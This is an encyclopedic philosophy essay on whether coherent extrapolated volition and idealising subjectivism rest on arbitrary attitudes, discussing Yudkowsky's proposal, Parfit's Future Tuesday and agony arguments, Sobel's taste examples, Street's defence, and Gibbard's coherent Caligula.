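# Arbitrariness objections to coherent extrapolated preferences as targets for AI values

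## Coherent extrapolated volition and the theories of value behind it

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a very powerful artificial intelligence should aim at. An AI built on it would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and act on those wants where they agree, rather than simply carrying out people's present wishes or following a moral code written by its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the idea in 2004. Philosophers had by then spent decades on a closely related view, that a person's good depends on what an improved version of that person would want.

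Critics call both the proposal and the philosophical view arbitrary. They claim that the standard of value rests on something for which nobody can give an adequate reason. This may be the wants that go into the process, or the choice of this process over another. To judge the objection, we need to know fairly exactly what the proposal is and which theory of value, if any, it depends on.

### The proposal, clause by clause

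*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this could tell Fred, open both boxes, quietly move the diamond, or let Fred make his mistake so that he takes more care next time. But handing over box A and considering the matter closed hardly seems helpful. Fred decided on box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's use of the word, was box B, because he would have chosen it had he known where the diamond was.

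So far this is barely controversial, because the step from the real Fred to a Fred who knows where the diamond is is so short that people take it without noticing. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks him a much harder question, which is what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, including answers to moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky grants that different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs. Even so, today's Fred has relevant wishes. He would not want anyone to cover the solar system in paperclips, although he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

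Getting from the actual person to the improved one requires a specified set of changes, called an idealisation procedure. Yudkowsky gives his in a series of clauses that he calls poetic.

The first two are what people would wish if they "knew more" and "thought faster". The diamond illustrates the first. For the second, Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see a much simpler way after another week of thought. He "arbitrarily" declares that thinking faster also covers thinking smarter. This remark is only about wording, but it suggests how loose the specification is here.

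The third clause, "were more the people we wished we were", can override one of a person's aims, whereas in the case of the boxes a fact corrected only Fred's choice of means. In another example, Fred has decided to murder Steve. He explains that Steve hurts other people and somebody has to stop him, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. This puts one of Fred's wants above another, so the procedure has to determine which is more truly his.

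The next phrase is "had grown up farther together". People form their views in company, so a model of what humanity would want should include their influence on one another, and not only what each person would become alone "in a padded cell". Yudkowsky allows that the process might leave out some social forces as not worth extrapolating.

Under the remaining clauses, the AI should act where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". If the outcome depends on decisions humanity has yet to make, the AI should keep the options open. Coherence depends on how strong and settled preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and settled preference in a tenth of humanity might offset a weak and confused one in six tenths. Yudkowsky uses the working terms "spread" for how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is, "muddle"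 for how self-contradictory it is, and "distance" for how remote it is. The last pair of clauses, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted", applies the procedure to itself. People's views about which of their desires should count feed into the process, which may rewrite or replace itself as a result. If humanity turns out to want nothing coherent, the attempt should fail visibly and safely rather than have the AI guess.

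Yudkowsky contributed to Arbital, an online encyclopaedia that published a later restatement. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* replaces the poetic wording with conditions that mention the AI directly. The AI does what currently existing humans would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control or ability to change themselves. It does so only to the extent that most of them would predictably want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips under these conditions, but they might never agree on pizza toppings, in which case the AI should leave pizza toppings alone.

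Arbital's restatement drops the condition of growing up together and replaces being more the people we wish we were with self-knowledge and self-control. It is also more cautious about use, presenting CEV as a goal for builders who are extremely confident that they can point an AI at a complicated target, and recommending against trying it with the first such machine.

According to the entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate has taken place, writers now also often use "CEV" more loosely to mean whatever the idealised version of a single person would want, with no AI involved. Here it refers to the original proposal, which concerns an AI and all of humanity.

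### Why an idealised target

An AI that does what people ask can harm them when they are mistaken. Someone might reach for a glass of bleach, believing it is water. An AI with an accurate model of him will predict that he drinks from the glass, but a good AI should bring him water. Yudkowsky uses this example in a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), which places coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) among philosophers' theories of value. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, describes the motive for CEV as the worry that people's current wishes may also be confused, biased, inconsistent and self-destructive.

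Yudkowsky objects to writing down a list of what is good instead, partly because any such list will be too short. If human psychology contains a couple of hundred separate drives and the programmers copy only ten, a powerful AI would pursue those ten and disregard the rest entirely. It might, for example, keep people safe by taking away their liberty. Arbital cites the philosopher William Frankena, whose list of things good in themselves begins with life, consciousness, activity, health and several kinds of pleasure and continues for another 25 items, and even that list is surely incomplete.

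A list may also be wrong. Arbital suggests that the ancient Greeks would have told a superintelligence to optimise for glorious deaths in battle, and we have no special reason to think that our generation got everything right. Letting the AI's values drift would not help, because not every change is an improvement. So the Greeks would have needed an abstract description of which changes of mind count as progress. The candidates are changes that come from learning new facts, considering more arguments, and understanding oneself better, which are roughly the clauses of CEV.

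In the same comment under the article by Muehlhauser and Williamson, Yudkowsky uses a story about chess to explain why we shouldn't just tell an AI to do whatever is right and let it find out what that is. A philosophy undergraduate advises someone writing a chess program to have it make good moves, and explains that a good move is a wise and well-informed one that will not later prove to be bad. This is true but doesn't help the programmer, who needs a test that a machine can run, such as whether a position counts as a win under the rules. What people would want under stated improvements is a question about human minds whose answer a machine could at least begin to approximate, while "What is right?" is not yet a question of that kind. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*, similarly describes the aim as building a system that discovers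 which goals we would on reflection want it to have, rather than programming in a particular normative theory.

CEV's advocates also have a political motive: they hope that people who disagree about values can still agree on a procedure. Similarly, two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron would each object to giving a machine the other's figure as a fixed belief, and neither would be happy with a number halfway between, but they might agree to have the machine weigh the evidence by sound statistical rules. The comparison holds only to the extent that the procedure is neutral. The physicists also have an electron to measure, and the theories below differ on whether there is anything comparable for values.

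### Idealising subjectivism

The philosophical view behind much of this has several names. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, calls it idealising subjectivism and defines it as the view that a thing is intrinsically valuable relative to an agent if, only if, and because that agent would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealisation procedure. Versions of the view differ over which attitudes matter, such as desires, judgements, endorsements or commitments. The procedure might give the agent full information, vivid imagination, consistency or freedom from bias, or take the agent through a long process of argument. Value "relative to an agent" gives practical reasons to that agent, but not necessarily to anyone else.

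The words "and because" in the definition separate this theory from its rivals. Someone might believe that value is an objective feature of the world, as independent of us as the age of a rock, and that anyone with full information would recognise it, since that information would include the facts about value. She then accepts that a thing is valuable if and only if her idealised self would value it. But she thinks her idealised self would value it because it is valuable, just as a good geologist assigns a rock its true age. A subjectivist thinks the thing is valuable because the idealised self would value it. Without "and because", the definition would count both of them as subjectivists.

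Agreement among idealised selves would not show which of the two is right. Carlsmith points out that a subjectivist can hold that everyone would end up with the same attitudes, as long as the attitudes explain the value and not the reverse.

On Carlsmith's account, people are drawn to the view partly because they are suspicious of value as a brute fact about the world "out there". Philosophers trace a related thought to David Hume, that you can learn from the world how to achieve your ends, but not which ends to have. People also want what is valuable to be connected to what actually motivates us. A cruder subjectivism, on which whatever you now want is good for you, would satisfy all of this, but it leaves almost no room for being wrong. Idealisation allows for more error. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot that aliens have left as a prank. Betty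 is passionate about a cause, but would drop it if she saw that she mostly wanted to impress a friend. Harriet wants her colleague to suffer and wishes that she didn't. The theory allows one to say that all three are, or at least could be, making a mistake, without appealing to a standard outside them. It also fits how people deliberate, since they commonly ask questions like "what would I think if I weren't so angry?"

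These theories are old and disagree about whose reactions count. In 1952, Roderick Firth analysed moral statements in terms of how any ideal observer, impartial and aware of all the non-moral facts, would react, which gives everyone the same standard. Bernard Williams started from the individual. In "Internal and External Reasons" (reprinted in 1981), he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from motivations he already has. In his well-known example, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to mix petrol with tonic, believing the petrol is gin, but has no reason to drink the mixture.

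Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed and fully rational version of him would want his actual self to want. As Muehlhauser and Williamson explain, someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but his fully informed self has no desire to do so because he already knows. The ideal self therefore has to advise the actual self rather than replace him. Theories of this kind are called ideal advisor theories. Railton's account still draws criticism, for instance in Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025).

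Lewis (1989) gives the most compact version in *Dispositional theories of value*, where values are all and only those things that we would tend to value if conditions were ideal. Lewis recognized that this raises further questions, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Much of the arbitrariness debate consists of attempts to answer those two questions.

### One question, three answers

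Almost everyone, including philosophers of every school, agrees that it is bad to cause pain for fun. Sayre-McCord (1986), in *The Many Moral Realisms*, notes that realists and anti-realists alike can say that the Nazis were really bad, and that their dispute has disappointingly little to do with such verdicts. They disagree about what makes the verdicts true. A truth is stance-dependent if the attitudes of some agents, actual or hypothetical, make it true, and stance-independent if no agent's attitudes do.

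Robust realists hold that some normative truths are stance-independent and do not reduce to facts about anybody's attitudes. For them, tormenting someone for fun is bad because of what it is and what it does to the victim, and it would remain bad if every human being, fully informed and perfectly consistent, came to delight in it. The victim's own hatred of the pain may be part of what makes it bad. But that this hatred counts against the act is not up to the victim, the tormentor or anyone's idealised self. (Railton called his position realism too, but he explains a person's good by what a version of that person would want, so it is not realism of this robust kind.)

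An idealising subjectivist says instead that the act is bad relative to you because you, suitably idealised, would be against it. The same is presumably true for most people. A tormentor who would be ashamed on reflection is making a mistake by his own standards. But if his idealised self would still enjoy it, the theory does not imply that his cruelty is bad relative to him. You can still oppose him, with good reason relative to you.

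Constructivists hold that normative truths are whatever follows from a practical standpoint (the point of view of a creature that already values things and has to act), or whatever a specified procedure yields. Similarly, the rightful winner of a raffle is whoever the draw picks, and no prior fact settles who ought to have won. A constructivist might argue that a person who treats her own pain as a reason for others to stop must, to be consistent, treat their pain as a reason for her to stop. Cruelty would then be bad because her own values commit her to that conclusion, whether or not she has noticed.

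How widely constructivist norms apply depends on the theory's starting point. Constitutivists, one branch of constructivists, try to derive norms from what it is to be an agent, so that the norms would apply even to a tormentor. Other constructivists start from each person's particular values, which brings their view close to idealising subjectivism. It is not always clear that these two views differ in more than emphasis.

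### The target does not need the theory

Someone can propose CEV without accepting idealising subjectivism. The two look similar, but CEV is a proposal about what to build, while idealising subjectivism is a claim about what makes things valuable. Muehlhauser and Williamson draw a similar distinction. They say an ideal advisor theory tries to define what is of value to someone, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case, whereas extrapolation in an AI is a way of finding out what is of value with reasonable but not perfect accuracy.

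A robust realist could therefore favour CEV in the belief that well-informed, reflective humans are our best detectors of moral truth. Yudkowsky allows for this, writing that the process would find any chain of moral reasoning that would persuade every human who heard it with an open mind, though he doubts that one exists. Someone with no theory of value could favour CEV because it seems fair. Yudkowsky describes it as "just my attempt not to be a jerk" and says that a CEV "has no moral authority". His related theory about the meaning of "right" has a separate page, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*.

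Critics of CEV do not always distinguish the proposal to build it from the theory that idealised wants are what make things good. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), which argues for fixed minimum requirements on an AI's conduct, such as honesty and accuracy, calls CEV "volitional all the way down" because the criterion of correctness is still what humanity would want. That is roughly right about the machine, which consults only extrapolated wants and the facts it learns, but its builders need not think those wants are what makes anything good. A convinced idealising subjectivist, who does think so, might still refuse to build CEV because the extrapolation is too hard to get right, or because other people's idealised selves would want things that hers would hate.

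## The basic charge: attitudes held for no reason

Critics who call idealised attitudes arbitrary mean different things. Some mean that people hold the attitudes for no reason, as when a man prefers caramel ice cream to vanilla but can't name anything about caramel that makes it more worthy of preference. Some mean that the attitudes could easily have been different, as when a woman from Montreal loves ice hockey but would have loved rugby if she had grown up in Cardiff. Others object that nobody has given a rationale for some part of the theory, as would happen if a philosopher defined value as whatever you would want if you were fully informed and had just taken a cold shower. A choice can also be arbitrary because several options were equally good, as when a country decides that traffic will drive on the left. And a practice is arbitrary if it favours some people without justification,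 as when a judge gives lighter sentences to defendants from his home town.

An answer to one of these complaints may leave the others untouched. The hockey fan can give good reasons for loving hockey, even though an accident of birth led her to it. Hardly anyone could have ended up enjoying the sensation of being burned, yet it is not obvious that we have a reason for disliking it; we may simply dislike it. When David Enoch asks subjectivists why they idealise at all, he is questioning the process of idealisation rather than the desires it is applied to.

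The most basic objection is that idealised attitudes, however well informed, ultimately rest on attitudes people hold for no reason, and that such attitudes cannot make anything valuable.

### From the gods to the idealised self

The argument goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. *Moral Realism and Arbitrariness* (2005) quotes Peter Singer's version, which is about God's commands. If killing is wrong only because God forbade it, God might just as easily have commanded it, and then killing would have been right. Anyone who replies that it would still have been wrong is assuming a standard that does not depend on God.

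Put a fully informed and reflective version of yourself in God's place, and the argument runs as follows.

1. Your idealised self either has reasons for its attitudes or has none.
2. If it has reasons, then those reasons make things valuable, and its attitudes are only a response to them.
3. If it has no reasons, its attitudes are arbitrary.
4. Arbitrary attitudes have no authority: they cannot make anything valuable or give anyone a reason to act.

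Either way, value does not come from the attitudes of your idealised self, and idealising subjectivism is false.

"Reasons" here must mean reasons that don't come from the agent's own attitudes. Your idealised self may have many reasons that do. For example, it might want money because it wants a house, and a subjectivist can explain that reason.

Russ Shafer-Landau's *Moral Realism: A Defence* (2003) contains a well-known version of the dilemma. He aims it at constructivism, which he defines broadly enough to include ideal observer theories. According to Kawall's (2005) review of the book, Shafer-Landau asks whether the conditions that define the observer are themselves moral. If we require the observer to be honest and benevolent, we seem to have chosen these traits by a prior moral standard. If we leave them out, the observer's attitudes seem arbitrary and a poor foundation for morality.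 This dilemma is about how we define the ideal agent, whereas premises 1 and 2 are about the agent's reasons, but both raise the threat that whatever makes the attitudes trustworthy also makes them unnecessary as a foundation.

Michael Smith's objection concerns the desires from which the process starts. In a passage from *The Moral Problem* (1994), quoted by Sobel in *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons* (2019), he imagines people systematically justifying their desires, dropping some and acquiring others. But they begin from the desires they happen to have, and they might have begun with "any old set of desires", including one that would have led them to want the opposite. Smith concludes that what is desirable relative to a person is arbitrary too, and that this undermines its significance. He treats two complaints as one. The first, that I could have started elsewhere, is a weak objection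 on its own. I could also have grown up without learning any astronomy, but that doesn't undermine my belief in Neptune, because I have evidence for it. Smith needs the further claim that I have nothing comparable to support my starting desires.

Derek Parfit makes that claim explicitly. Parfit (2001) contrasts desire-based theories, on which all practical reasons come from our desires or aims, with value-based ones. In *On What Matters* (2011) he argues that if you trace any desire-based reason back far enough, you reach a desire that you have no such reason to have. I want to catch the train because I want to get to Leeds, and I want to get to Leeds because I want to see my sister, but eventually I reach a desire that no further desire supports. Parfit thinks such desires cannot give us reasons, so subjective theories are "built on sand". Here he states premise 4 and applies it to the desire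 at the start of the chain.

A subjectivist could quibble with premise 2, because attitudes might still matter when they respond to reasons. Sobel mentions the view that beauty is worth encountering and that loving it is worth even more. On that view, love adds value of its own only where the object already merits love, so love is not the source of value that subjectivists take it to be. Most subjectivists would do better to grant the first two premises and say that our most basic attitudes have no further reasons behind them.

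The word "arbitrary" may not mean the same thing in the two remaining premises, 3 and 4. If it means only "held for no reason", premise 3 is true by definition, but premise 4 needs an argument. If it means something worse, such as "capricious", premise 4 is plausible, but premise 3 no longer follows.

### Radios, grass and ice cream

In "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993), Warren Quinn imagines a man in an odd state that disposes him to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. He doesn't do this to hear music or the news, or for any other purpose. Quinn thinks this state gives the man no reason to turn on radios, and it is hard to disagree.

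However, the radio man may not have an attitude of the right kind. He turns on radios without enjoying it, valuing it, or seeing anything good about it. Carlsmith defines idealising subjectivism in terms of evaluative attitudes, and a bare tendency to act isn't one. Quinn's example is therefore a serious problem for anyone who thinks that desires are only dispositions to behave but still give us reasons. It is less relevant to a person who does favour something, but for no reason.

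In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but takes pleasure only in counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. Rawls accepted that counting grass would be central to this man's good. Many philosophers since then think it obvious that the man has no reason to count grass, even if he still wants to after excellent deliberation.

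Sobel finds this verdict odd, because we do not begrudge people stamp collecting or watching football. Perhaps the grass counter is wasting his life, but people can waste their lives on many things. Perhaps we imagine, despite what Rawls says, that he gets no pleasure from counting, but that could be true of other activities too. Sobel wonders whether we are simply harsher towards wastes of time that nobody actually pursues. To check, suppose a postman with a family and friends spends just ten minutes after lunch counting grass, and enjoys it. It seems to me that he has some reason to do so, the same sort that other people have for doing a crossword. Rawls's man probably troubles us because of everything missing from his life, which would trouble us just as much if he had a good reason for counting.

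Liking a flavour is the simplest case. Sobel imagines that a friend who is bringing dessert to a dinner party asks what he would like, and he says salty caramel. It would be very strange for the friend to reply that this preference is arbitrary, so there's no reason to think salty caramel would be better for him than a flavour he likes less. Sobel has a reason to choose salty caramel even if he admits that he has no reason to prefer it.

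"For no reason" describes the liking for caramel at least as well as it describes the other two, but having no reason to like caramel isn't a defect. So Premise 4 can't be true of every attitude that people hold for no reason.

Not everyone accepts the example. Chen (2011), in *Matters of Taste Are Not "Mere Matters of Taste"*, argues against the common view that our reasons about food depend essentially on our tastes. *Gastronomic Realism*, subtitled as a cautionary tale and written by someone who thinks there are no moral facts, points out that many arguments for moral realism seem to work equally well for realism about food. But defending premise 4 by saying that caramel is better than vanilla whatever anyone likes means accepting a claim that is hard to believe.

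### Reasons from mere liking

Sobel's main thesis, which he calls the Modest Claim, is that in matters of mere taste, what a person favours can help to ground her reasons, provided she has an accurate idea of what the options are like. The claim is deliberately weak. It allows that these reasons may be outweighed, and that there may be other reasons, including moral ones, that have nothing to do with what she favours. Sobel lists T. M. Scanlon, Smith and several other prominent philosophers who nonetheless reject it.

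Parfit thinks we have no reasons to like or dislike sensations as such, and that pain is bad because we dislike the sensation. So on his view a liking or disliking held for no reason does ground reasons. Sobel asks why desires should be any different, since both are contingent attitudes that we have no reason to have, and finds no answer in Parfit. Smith has a similar problem. He suggests that taste might give us reasons because all rational agents would agree that someone who wants chocolate has a reason to go for it. But then all rational agents would agree that an arbitrary preference can ground a reason.

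Sobel thinks the argument about God seems so strong because we are already sure that torturing babies for fun is wrong, whatever God thinks of it. We believe that something about the act itself deserves condemnation, and we cannot see how anyone's attitude could change that. God's unguided preferences then seem arbitrary, because they would match the answer we know to be right only by chance. Ice cream is different, because hardly anyone believes there is a right answer about caramel that our likings might miss.

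In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, Enoch offers a test for the same contrast. A child says he's glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's disgusting. This is a joke because there is nothing wrong with spinach for someone who likes it. But it isn't funny when a woman says she's glad she wasn't brought up as a racist, because then she would have had racist views, and those are wrong. Enoch is a moral realist, but even he takes the test to show that some subjects depend only on us and what we like.

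Sobel considers another reading of the argument about God in a footnote. Even if nobody has a prior view about praying five times a day, it may still seem that God's loving it could not, by itself, create a duty to do it. The problem would then be that attitudes are the wrong kind of thing to create duties, whether or not there is a correct answer that they could get wrong. Sobel finds this less convincing, especially when the question is what is good for me. My liking a colour does seem able to give me a reason to paint my walls that colour.

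His defence also helps to separate an attitude held for no further reason from a capricious one. A capricious person wants caramel, sends it back for vanilla, and would have wanted whatever came into his head. Someone who likes caramel likes how it tastes, has probably liked it for years, and would stop ordering it if the recipe changed. His liking depends on the caramel's qualities, even if none of them requires him to like it. Such likings also have causes. Sobel notes that it is no accident that people enjoy sex and high-calorie food, since creatures that didn't would have left fewer descendants. This doesn't justify the likings, but it does make the spinning wheel a poor comparison.

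Choosing arbitrarily is also different from liking something for no reason. *Authoritatively Normative Concepts* (2016) analyses the "ought" that has real authority over what to do in terms of the norms for selecting things non-arbitrarily. Even if this analysis is right, a man who picks caramel because he likes it has not picked arbitrarily, as he would have by tossing a coin. Premise 4 treats his lack of a reason for liking caramel as if it removed his reason for choosing it.

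The usual reply is that our reasons in matters of taste come from pleasure. Caramel pleases one person and vanilla another, and each should choose what pleases them. Sobel asks what pleasure is. If it is a sensation that we like for how it feels, then our reasons still depend on a liking. If it is a particular feeling that is good for us whether we like it or not, then a feeling I am indifferent to could be good for me, which is hard to believe. It is also hard to find one feeling that a warm bath, a close tennis match and sexual excitement have in common.

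Scanlon holds that wanting a sensation changes the whole experience, and that the changed experience gives us the reason. But a person might want the original sensation and not like the changed one. Others say that the combination of a sensation and a liking for it is what has value. This seems to me to restate the subjectivist's view. If the sensation is worthless on its own and nothing warrants the liking, it is mysterious why the two together should be worth having, unless it is simply good to get what you like. Sobel (2005), in *Pain for objectivists*, had already concluded that Scanlon and Parfit offer no plausible alternative to desire as the ground of these reasons.

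Sobel acknowledges that his reply is safe only for matters of taste. He thinks it isn't enough to add that my attitudes only ground reasons for me, whereas God's were supposed to bind everyone, because we can also be confident of right answers about a single person's reasons. For example, I have a reason to avoid agony next year whether or not I care about it now. This limit is awkward for CEV. Sobel's reply best protects preferences like those about pizza toppings, which the AI in Arbital's example leaves alone. The wants that CEV would act on include wants about how people should treat each other, and many of us think people can be mistaken about that.

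### Oughts from oughts

In online discussions of CEV, one critic asks more bluntly why you ought to follow your extrapolated preferences at all. The objection is roughly Shafer-Landau's dilemma. If the idealisation procedure includes moral knowledge, it is circular. If it includes only ordinary facts and better reasoning, it yields a fact about what some improved person would want, and we can still ask whether that would be good.

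A defender answers that the procedure only draws inferences from oughts you already hold. If you ought to care about some things, and to care about them coherently, then you ought to care about whatever they imply. Besides, nearly everyone accepts that some changes, such as getting enough sleep, would improve their moral judgement. The critic replies that sleep cures tiredness but does not show that a rested person's judgement is correct.

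The defender is right that many extrapolated preferences need no new source of authority. If I want my children to be healthy and I learn that the paint on their toys is poisonous, I don't need a theory of value to justify getting rid of the toys. But an inference can only pass on the authority its premises already have, and the critic was asking what authority the premises have.

Consistency can't supply the missing reason either, since there is usually more than one way to become consistent. Suppose I believe that everyone's welfare matters equally, and I discover that this commits me to giving away my house. I can become consistent by giving away the house or by giving up the principle. Another participant in the discussion says that most people think their moral views should be consistent, but they also think that nobody should torture their family, and they would not say that consistency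 matters more. The defender accepts this and recommends taking only those steps towards consistency that a person endorses, starting with the least controversial, and refusing clever arguments with horrifying conclusions. This advice is sensible, but it relies even more heavily on the person's present attitudes.

A subjectivist can do better than appeal to consistency. Some philosophers hold that our likings, too, only put pressure on us to be coherent and give us no real reasons. Sobel answers with the example of a new ice cream flavour that you would love but have never heard of. Ordering something else wouldn't be irrational or inconsistent, yet an adviser who knew of the flavour and wanted what was good for you would tell you about it. You have a reason to try it because you would like it, and that reason doesn't have to be inferred from your existing oughts.

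The two sides, then, disagree about premise 4. The critic thinks that an attitude held for no further reason cannot support an ought, and the defender thinks that some such attitudes can. (Realists may have to answer a similar charge, since they too stop at facts they cannot explain.) The caramel example shows that the critic is wrong about attitudes in general. She can still insist on the premise for morality by arguing that moral questions have right answers that even an idealised self might miss. But that is already a form of realism, so she cannot use the charge of arbitrariness to argue for realism.

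## Contingent starting points and coherent agents with terrible ends

Even if liking caramel for no reason is not a defect, you might still share Michael Smith's worry that your reflection could have started from other desires. If idealising subjectivism is true, a being that started from very different desires and reflected just as carefully would have very different values without making a mistake.

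The philosopher Sharon Street uses the term "ideally coherent eccentrics" for agents whose ends are consistent and fully informed but strike us as absurd or terrible. Critics use them to test a theory's extensional adequacy, meaning whether it agrees with our firm judgements about particular cases. Carlsmith is drawn to idealising subjectivism but doesn't think the view can avoid them. In *On the limits of idealized values* he mentions agents who maximise suffering, eat bricks, or don't care about their own future agony. He thinks subjectivists clearly have to accept that some of these agents are making no mistake by their own lights, though they can argue about which ones.

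### Pain on a future Tuesday

The most famous eccentric is a man in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) who cares about his future experiences in the normal way, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

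An idealisation procedure that only supplies facts and removes contradictions would leave this man's preference unchanged. Idealising subjectivism then seems to imply that he has most reason to choose the worse operation. Most of us think this is crazy, because the day of the week has nothing to do with whether a pain is worth avoiding.

Subjectivists could respond by requiring that an idealised person's preferences draw no arbitrary distinctions, an idea that *Natural Arbitrariness* (2010) associates with Michael Smith. Parfit replies that subjectivists aren't entitled to this requirement. He holds that preferring one thing to another is arbitrary if no fact about the two things gives us a reason to prefer it. To call the Tuesday man's preference arbitrary in this sense, we must already know that the day of the week gives him no reason for it, but subjectivists wanted to derive his reasons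 from his preferences.

Perhaps the subjectivist can object only that the man's values are needlessly complicated, like a law of physics that holds on every day but one. But we prefer simple theories in physics because we expect them to be closer to the truth. Carlsmith asks why we should apply the same standard to values if there is no independent truth for them to match. Someone may want his values to be simple, but that is one more preference, and the Tuesday man need not have it.

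The subjectivist also cannot say that the man is like someone who prefers caramel to vanilla, because that person would like the same taste on any day. The Tuesday man is horrified by the prospect of pain on Wednesday but indifferent to the same pain on Tuesday.

### The argument from agony

Parfit has another argument, the "Agony Argument", that doesn't need such a peculiar character. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, suspects it is Parfit's favourite, since it is the only one Parfit calls decisive. Parfit argues that we all have reasons now to avoid future agony, and that subjective theories can't account for these reasons because a consistent, fully informed person could be indifferent now to next year's agony. He concludes that subjective theories are false.

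A subjectivist could deny that such a person has any reason to avoid the agony, but this is very hard to believe. Sobel accepts the first premise, so he disputes the second.

The second premise is less secure than it looks. Agony is a strong sensation that the person desperately wants to stop, so someone who doesn't care today about his future agony will care a great deal when it comes. A subjectivist can say that the attitudes he will have then give him a reason now. This requires a theory that counts a person's attitudes over his whole life, not just those he would have if we idealised him now.

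But not all future attitudes seem to deserve this treatment. Suppose a generous woman learns that in old age she will become a miser and regret every gift she ever made. It is far from clear that she has a reason to stop giving now. The subjectivist must explain why the future hatred of pain counts and the future miserliness doesn't, without saying that pain is bad whatever anyone thinks of it. The subjectivist might answer that the value of a sensation depends on whether you like it while you have it, but the value of a gift doesn't depend on how you feel about it in old age. This seems reasonable, though it adds to the theory's original definition.

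### Street's defence of the Tuesday man

Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) argues that we have not imagined these agents in enough detail. She thinks that once we describe one fully, he turns out to be either less strange than he looked or so alien that our intuitions about him lose their force. A critical reply, "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), explains two ways in which she fills in Parfit's story.

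Suppose that the man's feelings change at midnight. For most of the week he arranges for any agony to fall on a Tuesday. On Tuesday he wakes up appalled and tries to cancel the operation. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. If so, our disapproval may really be moral. We may be objecting to what he does to his Tuesday self, much as we would object if he had booked the operation for his brother.

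Suppose instead that his indifference never changes, even on Tuesdays. Street calls this man Indy. Because of some bizarre evolutionary history, he feels detached from pain every Tuesday, as a Buddhist monk might from the heat of burning coals. He has the sensation but doesn't suffer in the ordinary way. It now seems quite sensible for him to have his operation on a Tuesday, just as the rest of us would rather have ours when the hospital has anaesthetic.

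According to the critical reply, Indy isn't the man Parfit had in mind. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. So his preference may depend on a difference in his experiences rather than on the day itself. A real test needs a man whose psychology is the same all week and who cares about Tuesday as such.

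To tell them apart, the critic offers Indy a choice. A machine that can produce any experience will give him either intense suffering on Tuesday, after convincing him that it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

The critic is right that Indy seems sane only because he doesn't suffer. But a subjectivist who counts future attitudes can agree that the man should choose Wednesday, since on Tuesday he will be in the machine, screaming to get out. A subjectivist who counts only informed attitudes will find this harder to agree with. The man screams because he mistakenly believes it is Wednesday, so on her view his screams might not count.

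### Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the facts, including what it is like to be his victims, and has no conflicting wishes. Idealising subjectivism implies that his victims' suffering is valuable relative to him and that he has reason to torture them.

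Caligula's case conflicts with a moral judgement, whereas the Tuesday man's conflicted with our ideas about prudence. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, acknowledges that realists can easily accommodate this judgement. A subjectivist can oppose Caligula, as she can any tormentor, but she can't say that he is overlooking a reason to stop.

Street's approach suggests that when we try to imagine an ideally coherent Caligula, we mistakenly picture the real one, who presumably wanted other things besides suffering, such as safety and admiration. Most cruel people love somebody, or want to be able to justify themselves, and reflection can start from there. An agent with no such motives would be more like a very intelligent crocodile than a wicked man. It's not so obvious that this agent would be overlooking a reason to stop, though we would have excellent reasons to protect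 ourselves from it.

A realist will answer that Caligula's victims suffer just as much however strange we imagine him to be, and that, unlike a crocodile, he asks himself what he ought to do and concludes that he ought to torture people. If that question has an answer that doesn't depend on him, his conclusion is wrong. But realists and subjectivists disagree about whether it has such an answer, and our horror at what he does can't settle the disagreement, because subjectivists are horrified too.

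People are more inclined to think that some moral questions have a single right answer than others. Hopster discusses experiments in which researchers describe a disagreement and ask whether at least one side must be mistaken. In a study by Wright and colleagues, most participants classified the acceptability of abortion in the first trimester as a moral issue, but they treated it as objective in only 15% of cases. For robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, the figure was between 60% and 85%. However, participants may have been thinking of disagreements among ordinary human beings, and might judge a creature with no human sympathies differently.

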